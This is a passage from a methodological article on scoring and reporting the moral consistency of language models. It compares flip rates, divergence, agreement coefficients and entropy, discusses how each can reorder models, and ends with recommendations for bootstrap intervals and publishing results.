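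Gemini's mean divergence could come from very different kinds of behaviour. Assuming again that the score is in nats, three confident reversals, each from 90% to 10%, would account for 93% of it, with no change on the other 247 comparisons. Shifts from 99% to 85% on about 18% of the comparisons would produce the whole amount without any flips. A user would be right to worry about the confident reversals but might never notice the smaller shifts.

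Liang concludes that the new score can reveal instability that agreement between verdicts would miss. This is true of Gemini if its shifts were of the second sort. But a study that reported only divergence would rank SmolLM2 as more stable than Gemini, even though almost three in ten of SmolLM2's decisions changed. The pilot used 50 dilemmas and one model of each type, so it shows that the rankings can reverse but not how common this is.

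### Distance from the boundary

Whether a shift in probability flips the verdict depends on where the shift starts, which researchers can measure separately. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (Sauter and Schirmer, 2026) reports the average shift in a model's preference, the flip rate across the 50% line, and the "boundary mass", the share of dilemmas on which the model's preference lies within a chosen distance of 50%.

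One study added context that tends to change people's judgments to 302 of the ambiguous MoralChoice scenarios. Some versions spelled out the benefits of breaking a moral rule, some described a victim's suffering vividly, and some replaced a stranger with a relative. Each of 22 models gave 60 answers per scenario, ten for each of six question forms. The added context made nearly all the models more willing to break the rule, mostly by 5 to 15 percentage points. These changes are morally relevant, so a flip need not be a fault, but shifts and flips are related in the same way as when a question is reworded.

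Models that strongly favoured following the rule in the original scenarios shifted about as much, on average, as models that didn't, but a flip rate will usually score the two groups very differently. Suppose one model's probability of breaking a rule rises from 15% to 25%, and another's from 45% to 55%. Both shift by ten points, but only the second model's verdict flips. The first has the larger Jensen-Shannon divergence, 0.011 bits against 0.007, because divergence gives more weight to changes near 0% and 100%. The two models therefore tie on average shift, while the first ranks as more consistent by flip rate and the second by divergence.

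### How often divergence and flips misorder models

*How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (Felicio, 2026) shows how often divergence and flips rank compressed models differently. Compression reduces the computing resources a model needs, for example by rounding its weights or removing some of them, and developers want to know how much the result differs from the original. The study compared 802 compressed or otherwise altered copies of 19 open models with their originals on five sets of text. At each position in a text, both versions were given the same preceding words, and a flip meant that their most likely next tokens differed. The study measured flips on mathematics problems, exam questions and encyclopedia articles, not on moral verdicts.

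Felicio then took all pairs of copies whose flip rates differed by at least 10% and counted how often the copy with more flips had the smaller divergence. Total variation, the other measure in the table, is half the sum of the absolute changes in probability. With two options, it is the absolute change in either option's probability.

| Copies compared | Misordered by Kullback-Leibler divergence | Misordered by total variation |
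|---|---|---|
| Same original model, same text | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Same original model, different texts | 8.1% | 0.7% |
| Different models and texts | 10.8% | 1.3% |

Averaging again explains the difference. When probabilities change only slightly, the Kullback-Leibler divergence grows with the square of the change, while the chance of a flip grows in proportion to the change. Suppose a model chooses between two options, giving each a probability near 50%, and two copies of it are altered. In the first copy, every probability shifts by two percentage points. In the second, one probability in 25 shifts by ten points and the rest stay the same. The mean divergence is the same in both copies, because squaring makes one large shift count as much as 25 small ones. But the average shift is five times as large in the first copy, so about five times as many of its decisions will flip if the original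 probabilities are spread evenly around 50%.

Felicio found the same pattern in real text. On school mathematics problems, where the models were nearly certain of most tokens, a few positions accounted for most of the divergence, so the same amount of divergence corresponded to fewer flips than on ordinary prose. Taking the square root of the divergence at each position before averaging avoids the problem, but published reports usually give only the plain average.

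Within one model and one text, divergence ranked the copies almost perfectly. The misordering rate was highest, at 10.8%, when the models and texts both differed. That figure doesn't apply directly to moral consistency studies, which usually compare different models but normally give them all the same dilemmas.

Total variation may not solve the problem for moral verdicts either. In Felicio's data, the flip rate was between 0.89 and 1.29 times the total variation for 95% of the copies, but this ratio depends on how often a model's top two options are nearly level. On dilemmas that leave a model close to indifferent, a small total variation can accompany many flips. In the moral pilot, SmolLM2's flip rate was 29.2%, more than five times its mean total variation, which Pinsker's inequality limits to about 5.4%.

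### Two older results

The problem of choosing between such scores goes back at least to the 2023 MoralChoice survey, in which Scherrer and colleagues plotted each model's entropy within each question form against its inconsistency between forms.

Most models were certain under each question form and differed mainly in whether their answers agreed across forms. The two scores rank the six small models described earlier in opposite orders. OpenAI's three come ahead of flan-t5-small and the two BLOOMZ models on within-form entropy but behind them on question-form consistency. Scherrer and colleagues read the two scores together as a diagnosis, not as rival rankings.

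That plot shows models from 2023, when most were uncertain about the ambiguous scenarios. Sauter and Schirmer used the same question forms and found that 19 of their 22 models usually favoured following the rule, and that newer releases from most companies were more decided than older ones. For some of these models, the median probability of breaking the rule, averaged over all six forms, was below 25%. On a scenario with an average that low, a model that was certain under every form could reverse its verdict under at most one of the six. A model that reverses under half of the forms, like the wording-led judge, can't have an average this low. As models move away from 50%, flips should become less common, while divergence can remain sensitive to changes in their confidence.

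The other result comes from Moore and colleagues, who found that base models were more consistent than fine-tuned ones, except for Llama 3 on paraphrases. On related questions about one topic, for instance, the fine-tuned Llama 3 had an average inconsistency of 0.19, compared with 0.12 for its base model. The fine-tuned model's inconsistency also varied more between topics, from 0 to 0.45, while the base model's ranged from 0.07 to 0.20.

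This ranking might not hold if one counted changed answers instead, because hedging by the base models may explain part of it. On euthanasia, the fine-tuned Llama 3 scored about 0.4 and the base model about 0.2, and the base model's lower confidence could account for the whole gap. Suppose that each model supports euthanasia on half of the questions and opposes it on the other half, so that their top answers are equally inconsistent. If the fine-tuned model's probability of support alternates between 97% and 3%, it scores 0.4 on the square-root scale that the paper's published ceilings imply. If the base model's probability alternates between 77% and 23%, it scores 0.2.

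But a base model that alternated between 98% and 55% support would also score about 0.2. Its top answer would never change, so it would be more consistent by flip rate too. The published averages fit both possibilities.

The claim that the advantage of base models would shrink or disappear under a flip-rate score is therefore a conjecture, though one pattern in the data makes it plausible. A model whose probabilities are close to 0% or 100% should score near zero on topics where its answers agree and near the maximum where they conflict, as the fine-tuned Llama 3 did. A model with less extreme probabilities should get middling scores everywhere, as the base model did. The researchers could settle the question by counting the changes in top answers, and they would need no new answers from the models if they kept the original probabilities.

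### One score, different tests

The same score can also rank models in opposite orders when researchers change the test. A different formula won't remove these reversals, because the models respond differently to different changes. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva's flip rates are the clearest example. The columns below run from the model with the lowest entropy on repeated questions to the one with the highest.

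| Change | GPT-4.1 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Qwen2.5 72B | DeepSeek V3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding a persuasive cue | 12.1% | 10.7% | 10.0% | 10.6% |
| Asking for the explanation before the verdict | 21% | 13% | 30% | 27% |
| Moving the instructions to the system message | 39% | 11% | 21% | 19% |
| Removing the instructions | 47% | 53% | 69% | 51% |

GPT-4.1 is the steadiest of the four models when the researchers repeat a question or remove the instructions, but it flips the most when they add a persuasive cue or move the instructions. Low entropy means a model's answers to one prompt are predictable, but its answer may still change when the prompt does.

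The differences in the first row are small, but noise hides part of the contrast. Subtracting each model's pairwise flip rate on repeated questions (converted earlier from the published noise floors) from these figures leaves about 9.5 percentage points for GPT-4.1, 6.6 for Claude, 3.5 for Qwen and 1.7 for DeepSeek, the reverse of their order on entropy. The subtraction is crude, because noise and the effect of a cue don't just add up, and subtracting unequal noise from similar totals leaves lower scores for the noisier models. The result still suggests that cues cause a larger share of GPT-4.1's flips than of DeepSeek's. That doesn't necessarily count against GPT-4.1, because some of the cues were relevant evidence.

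The result for moved instructions needs more caution because it rests on 100 unaltered posts that the researchers chose using GPT-4.1's first verdicts. They picked equal numbers of posts where GPT-4.1 had blamed the narrator, the other party, everyone and no one. Half of its verdicts in the sample therefore blamed everyone or no one, and these are the most fragile kinds. The other models may have judged many of the same posts differently. The selection could therefore make GPT-4.1 look less stable than it would on a random sample.

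The selection can't explain everything, however. When the researchers asked for the explanation first, GPT-4.1 flipped on only 21% of the same 100 posts, fewer than Qwen or DeepSeek. When they moved the instructions instead, its rate rose to 39%, while Claude's fell slightly, from 13% to 11%. The gap between 39% and 11% is far too large to be chance with samples of this size, so GPT-4.1 does seem to have been particularly sensitive to where the instructions appeared.

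A researcher needs to know how a model reacts to edits in general before attributing its flips to a particular change. Yang and colleagues swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer on 14.9% of them. When they instead paraphrased one sentence, it changed its answer on 14.1%, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. A ranking of models by their flips after a gender swap might therefore mostly reflect how each model reacts to any edit. Yang and colleagues also reanalysed an earlier study that had found models sensitive to patients' gender and style of writing. Only five of 120 tests showed a significantly larger effect than rewording. The same method did detect gender bias when models guessed people's occupations from short biographies, so it can still find effects beyond those of paraphrasing.

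## Which score answers which question, and how to report it

Each consistency score measures something different about a model, so a researcher should decide what to measure before choosing a score. The last column of the table ranks the four invented models from most to least consistent. The order changes between rows even though the models' answers stay the same.

| Question | Score | Publish with it | Order of the models |
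|---|---|---|---|
| If a user asks again, how often will the verdict differ? | Pairwise flip rate | Whether the repeats share one wording | A, B, C, D |
| How many dilemmas are unsettled? | Any-flip rate | Number of repeats | A and B tied, D, C |
| Do verdicts track differences between dilemmas? | Fleiss' kappa or Krippendorff's alpha | Base rates | B, C, D, A |
| How spread out are the answers? | Item entropy | Number of repeats and of answer options | A, B, D, C |
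| Does wording move the verdicts? | Jensen-Shannon divergence between wordings | Entropy within each wording | Needs several wordings |

The right score depends on what the model is for. A company whose chatbot gives moral advice will mostly care about the pairwise flip rate. An ethics committee that uses a model to pick out troubling cases needs a high kappa, because a model that calls nearly everything permissible doesn't help it, even if the answers are consistent. If users might reword a question until they get the answer they want, the relevant score is the divergence between wordings. Researchers should also name their main score before they see the results. Otherwise they can compute all five and report the one that favours their preferred model.

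### Is less inconsistency always better?

Most of these scores count every change of verdict against the model. In a 2026 position paper, *Position: It's Time to Optimize for Self-Consistency*, Pres, Li and colleagues argue that developers should optimise for consistency between answers. They blame several failures of language models on specifying and evaluating behaviour one answer at a time. For example, a model that adapts its answers too much to each user may look fine until someone compares what it told different people.

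Stenseke, Kierans and colleagues, in *Position: Why LLMs Should Be Reasonably Morally Inconsistent*, object to benchmarks that treat moral consistency as an unqualified good. They distinguish six notions of moral consistency and argue that inconsistency of each kind is sometimes justified and even desirable. They would keep consistency as a defeasible norm, which a model should follow unless there is a recognisable moral or contextual reason not to, and the model should make that reason transparent. Itamar Pres is an author of both papers, and their positions are compatible if consistency is a default that good reasons can override.

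Flip rates, agreement coefficients and entropy measure only a small part of what people mean by moral consistency. They measure whether a model gives the same verdict when a dilemma is repeated and, if the study includes several wordings, when it is reworded. Kappa and alpha also take into account whether verdicts differ between dilemmas, but not whether they differ for good reasons. None of the scores can apply the test that Stenseke and colleagues propose, because they are calculated from verdicts alone, without the reasons behind them. If one model changes its verdict because a new wording brought out a relevant fact, and explains this, while another changes its verdict because of a comma, each is counted as having flipped once.

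These scores also don't measure consistency between verdicts on different dilemmas. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) tests one form of it, transitivity, by asking models to choose between violations of different moral values. A model might always prefer lying to breaking a promise, breaking a promise to stealing, and stealing to lying. No ranking of the three fits those choices. But the model answers each question the same way every time, so its flip rate and entropy are zero, and its kappa is 1 as long as both answer labels occur.

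Another form of consistency concerns how verdicts change as the stakes rise. In *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, a customer-service agent had to decide whether to recommend an upgrade to a confused elderly customer. GPT-5.4 recommended it less and less often as the price rose to the fourth of five levels, then more often at the fifth. Flip rates, kappa and entropy can't detect this reversal, because shuffling the rows of a verdict table with one row per price doesn't change them. They also can't detect contradictions between a model's stated reasons, which Nokhiz and colleagues found in up to 78% of comparisons.

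A model can be steadier and still make worse decisions. In another scenario from *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, an agent for a financial service could either explain a data policy itself or send the customer to the published version. Claude Sonnet 4.6 explained it almost every time and received the maximum score for decisiveness. The researchers then added facts that settled which option was better. In one version, the legal team had reported errors in the internal documents and the customer preferred to read the policy online, but Claude still explained it. Its published score implies that it chose the better option in just over 70% of all the settled cases, where guessing would give 50%. GPT-5.4 was less consistent on the open dilemma but got every settled case right. Claude's combined score for this scenario is still much higher, at 0.81 against 0.41, because three of the score's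 four components reward regularity on the open dilemma. The researchers warn that training a model to raise this score could encourage rigid rule-following.

Consistency is only a rough guide to competence in general. *A preliminary experiment regarding consistency as a measure*, posted on the forum LessWrong, compared how well and how consistently 32 models rated critiques in conceptual domains. The correlation between error and inconsistency was 0.38 without one accurate but extremely inconsistent model, and 0.19 with it. The rank correlation barely changed. The task wasn't a moral one, so this is weak evidence about moral verdicts.

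### Is steady indifference a fault?

If a model answers a hard dilemma as the coin-tosser does, splitting evenly between "permissible" and "wrong" under every wording, is that a flaw?

*Moral Competence Before Moral Content* treats this as a failure, since people in indistinguishable situations get opposite treatment for no moral reason. Its decisiveness score for a single verdict rate $p$ simplifies to $(2p-1)^2$, so a score of 0.20 corresponds to a split of about 72 to 28. In the financial scenario, six of nine models scored below 0.20. The score doesn't require a model to take sides, so a model that always waits for a human to decide counts as fully decisive.

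Nokhiz and colleagues add that developers can't align a model with human values if it doesn't reliably represent its own commitments. They also cite an experiment in which ChatGPT's inconsistent advice on trolley problems shifted people's judgments more than they realized. If advice generally has this effect, random verdicts can leave two users with opposite convictions without either knowing that the difference arose by chance.

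However, thoughtful people disagree about hard dilemmas, and a model that always gives the same verdict pushes all its users one way. Russo and colleagues therefore treat moral advice as matching the distribution of human judgments. By that standard, a model's verdicts should split evenly where people's do. Moore's team found that models were less consistent on controversial topics such as euthanasia than on uncontroversial ones such as Thanksgiving. In *Can AI Hold Consistent Values?*, an article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), Moore suggests that a model offering a range of ideas may be, in that respect, unbiased.

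That inference needs care because the study compared answers across paraphrases, formats and languages. A model that supports euthanasia under one wording of a question and opposes it under another isn't even-handed towards the person who happened to use the first wording.

A larger problem with the defence of indifference is that it describes the whole collection of answers, but each user usually sees only one. Someone who reads "wrong" can't know that the next person will read "permissible". If a model always answers that reasonable people disagree, each user can see its indifference, and its entropy is zero if the researcher counts this answer as a verdict. Similarly, if two patients need the same kidney, a model that always proposes drawing lots gives an open and repeatable answer. If sampling noise picks the patient instead, the user can't see that the choice was random, and the next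 run may pick the other patient.

Steady indifference seems to be a fault in an adviser that could have admitted it and didn't. It is much harder to call it a fault when a prompt allows only two actions and forbids refusal, because an even split may be the only way for a model's answers to reflect that neither action is better. A researcher can test this by adding an option such as "both are acceptable". If the divided answers move there, the forced choice caused the inconsistency. If they keep alternating between "permissible" and "wrong", the model is wavering. The test should also include some clear-cut dilemmas, in case the model uses the new option for everything.

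### When a difference between models is real

A gap between two scores may only reflect which dilemmas the researcher collected. Researchers usually estimate this uncertainty with the bootstrap. A program draws dilemmas at random from the verdict table, with replacement, until it has as many as the table contains, so some appear more than once and others not at all. It computes the score on this new sample, repeats the process a few thousand times, and takes the middle 95% of the results as the 95% confidence interval. For kappa and alpha, it must recompute the base rates for each new sample.

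The program must draw whole dilemmas, not single answers or pairs of answers. Model D's ten answers to each of 100 dilemmas form 4,500 pairs, of which 22.2% differ. Treating the pairs as independent gives an interval of about ±1.2 percentage points. But all the differing pairs come from the 40 split dilemmas, and another set of 100 might easily contain 35 or 45 split dilemmas. Drawing whole dilemmas gives an interval of ±5.3 points, more than four times as wide.

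Extra repeats can't make up for a shortage of dilemmas. For a score averaged over $N$ dilemmas with $n$ repeats each, the sampling variance is roughly

$$\frac{1}{N}\left(\sigma_d^2+\frac{\sigma_r^2}{n}\right),$$

where $\sigma_d^2$ is the variance between dilemmas and $\sigma_r^2$ is the noise from a single repeat. More repeats shrink only the second term. Ayyagari ran into this limit with leaderboards that rank models by a judge's verdicts. Gemini 2.5 Pro judged ten models ten times over, and its re-runs hardly changed the ranking. But when the bootstrap redrew both prompts and runs, four to six of the nine pairs of neighbours in the ranking were statistically indistinguishable. The main cause was the limited number of prompts, so a perfectly repeatable judge would have had the same problem.

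The wordings used in a test are a sample of the ways people might ask the question. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* put each wording to each model 100 times, which makes the margin of error for that wording small. For several models, the standard deviation across five paraphrases was about ten times as large as that margin. An interval computed from one wording is therefore a poor guide to how the model will answer people who phrase the question differently.

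To compare two models' flip rates, both models should judge the same dilemmas, and each bootstrap resample should use the same dilemmas for both and record the difference between their rates. Suppose rewording flips one model's verdict on 20 of 100 dilemmas and another's on 12, all among those 20. The models differ on only eight dilemmas, and the first model flipped on all eight, so the paired interval for the difference is 8 points give or take about 5, which excludes zero. Ignoring the pairing widens it to 8 points give or take 10, which includes zero. The models' separate intervals, roughly 12% to 28% and 6% to 18%, overlap, so a reader who saw only those could miss the difference.

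Madur used a paired bootstrap to test whether five models agree more in reasoning mode. On 21 scenarios where their verdicts differed without reasoning, alpha between the models rose from 0.08 to 0.23 when reasoning was on. The interval for this 0.15 increase runs from −0.05 to 0.36, so the increase could be due to chance. Three of the 21 scenarios were variants of one story, so Madur rightly repeated the analysis with those three drawn as a group. The interval hardly changed.

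The way Madur chose those scenarios is another reason for caution. The models had disagreed on them without reasoning, and if some of that disagreement was noise, asking again without reasoning would probably have raised agreement too. All five models had agreed on the other 79 scenarios by construction, so alpha there started at 1.00 and could not rise. It fell to 0.95. Researchers can avoid this problem by using one set of answers to choose the hard dilemmas and another to measure agreement.

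Ranking many models also produces false differences. Nine models make 36 pairs, so even if all nine were equally consistent, the 95% interval for the difference would be expected to exclude zero in about two pairs.

### Ten pairs or 1,895 dilemmas

Madur tested rewording with only ten pairs of paraphrases. Every model, with and without reasoning, gave matching verdicts on nine or ten pairs, so the lowest score (0.90) and the highest (1.00) differ by one pair. The intervals around the scores are about ±0.20.

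Perfect scores are easy to overrate on a test this small. For ten matches out of ten, the textbook formula gives a confidence interval of zero width, and so does the bootstrap, since every resample contains only matches. An exact binomial calculation puts the lower limit at 69%. Ayyagari cites a 2025 paper by Bowyer and colleagues showing that textbook intervals greatly understate uncertainty on small benchmarks. Madur nevertheless rejects the hypothesis that rewording causes non-trivial flips. The ten configurations together produced six flips in 100 comparisons, which is encouraging, but all the comparisons use the same ten base scenarios, which are too few to show that current models are robust to paraphrase.

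Li and colleagues compared verdicts on 1,895 dilemmas, 847 from Reddit and 1,048 adapted from a Chinese benchmark. Their flip rates range from 15.9% to 31.8%, with intervals averaging about 3.6 points wide, roughly a tenth of the width of Madur's. They conclude that the differences between models are statistically meaningful. That is true of Ernie 4.5, whose interval starts at 29.8% while the next model's ends at 24.7%, but it can't be true of Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-OSS 20B, whose flip rates are 17.7% and 17.6%.

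These flips come from a change of language, not from paraphrase. The study therefore gives a precise estimate of a different quantity from the one Madur measured, and its narrow intervals don't support claims about rewording within one language. They also don't show how many of the flips would have occurred if the researchers had asked again in English.

### What to publish

The most useful table a study can publish lists each model's verdict counts for every dilemma, separately for each wording and with the same dilemma labels throughout. Anyone can then compute a different score, merge verdicts, or run a paired comparison. For 100 dilemmas with five verdicts, plus columns for refusals and unreadable replies, each model's table has 700 numbers per wording. Publishing the replies as well is better still, because other researchers can check how the study sorted them. Madur released 2,963 raw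 responses from an experiment that cost about $30 to run, so expense is rarely a good reason to withhold them.

Refusals and missing answers should be reported separately. Li and colleagues excluded failed requests, malformed replies and refusals as one group. This left between 762 and 847 valid verdicts on the 847 Reddit dilemmas, depending on the condition, so up to about a tenth were missing. With separate counts, readers could check whether the missing dilemmas were the ones on which models give inconsistent verdicts.

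Alongside the table, a study should state:

- the base rate of each verdict, for each model
- the number of repeats per dilemma and wording, and how much time passed between them
- the rules for split votes, "both" answers, refusals and unreadable replies
- the prompts, model versions and temperature
- a flip rate, an agreement coefficient and an entropy or divergence, each with an interval, plus intervals for the differences between models

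Temperature belongs on the list because *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* reports that changing it alone moved verdict rates by up to 48 percentage points. Ayyagari recommends re-running each judge at least five times and asks leaderboards to disclose which neighbouring ranks can't be separated. Studies of moral consistency could adopt both practices.

The summary for one model can be short. Model B's would read: 100 dilemmas, one wording, ten repeats each; 50% of answers "permissible"; ten dilemmas tied, no refusals; pairwise flip rate 5.6% (95% interval 2.8% to 8.9%); Fleiss' kappa 0.89 (0.82 to 0.94); mean item entropy 0.10 bits (0.05 to 0.16), uncorrected for sample size.
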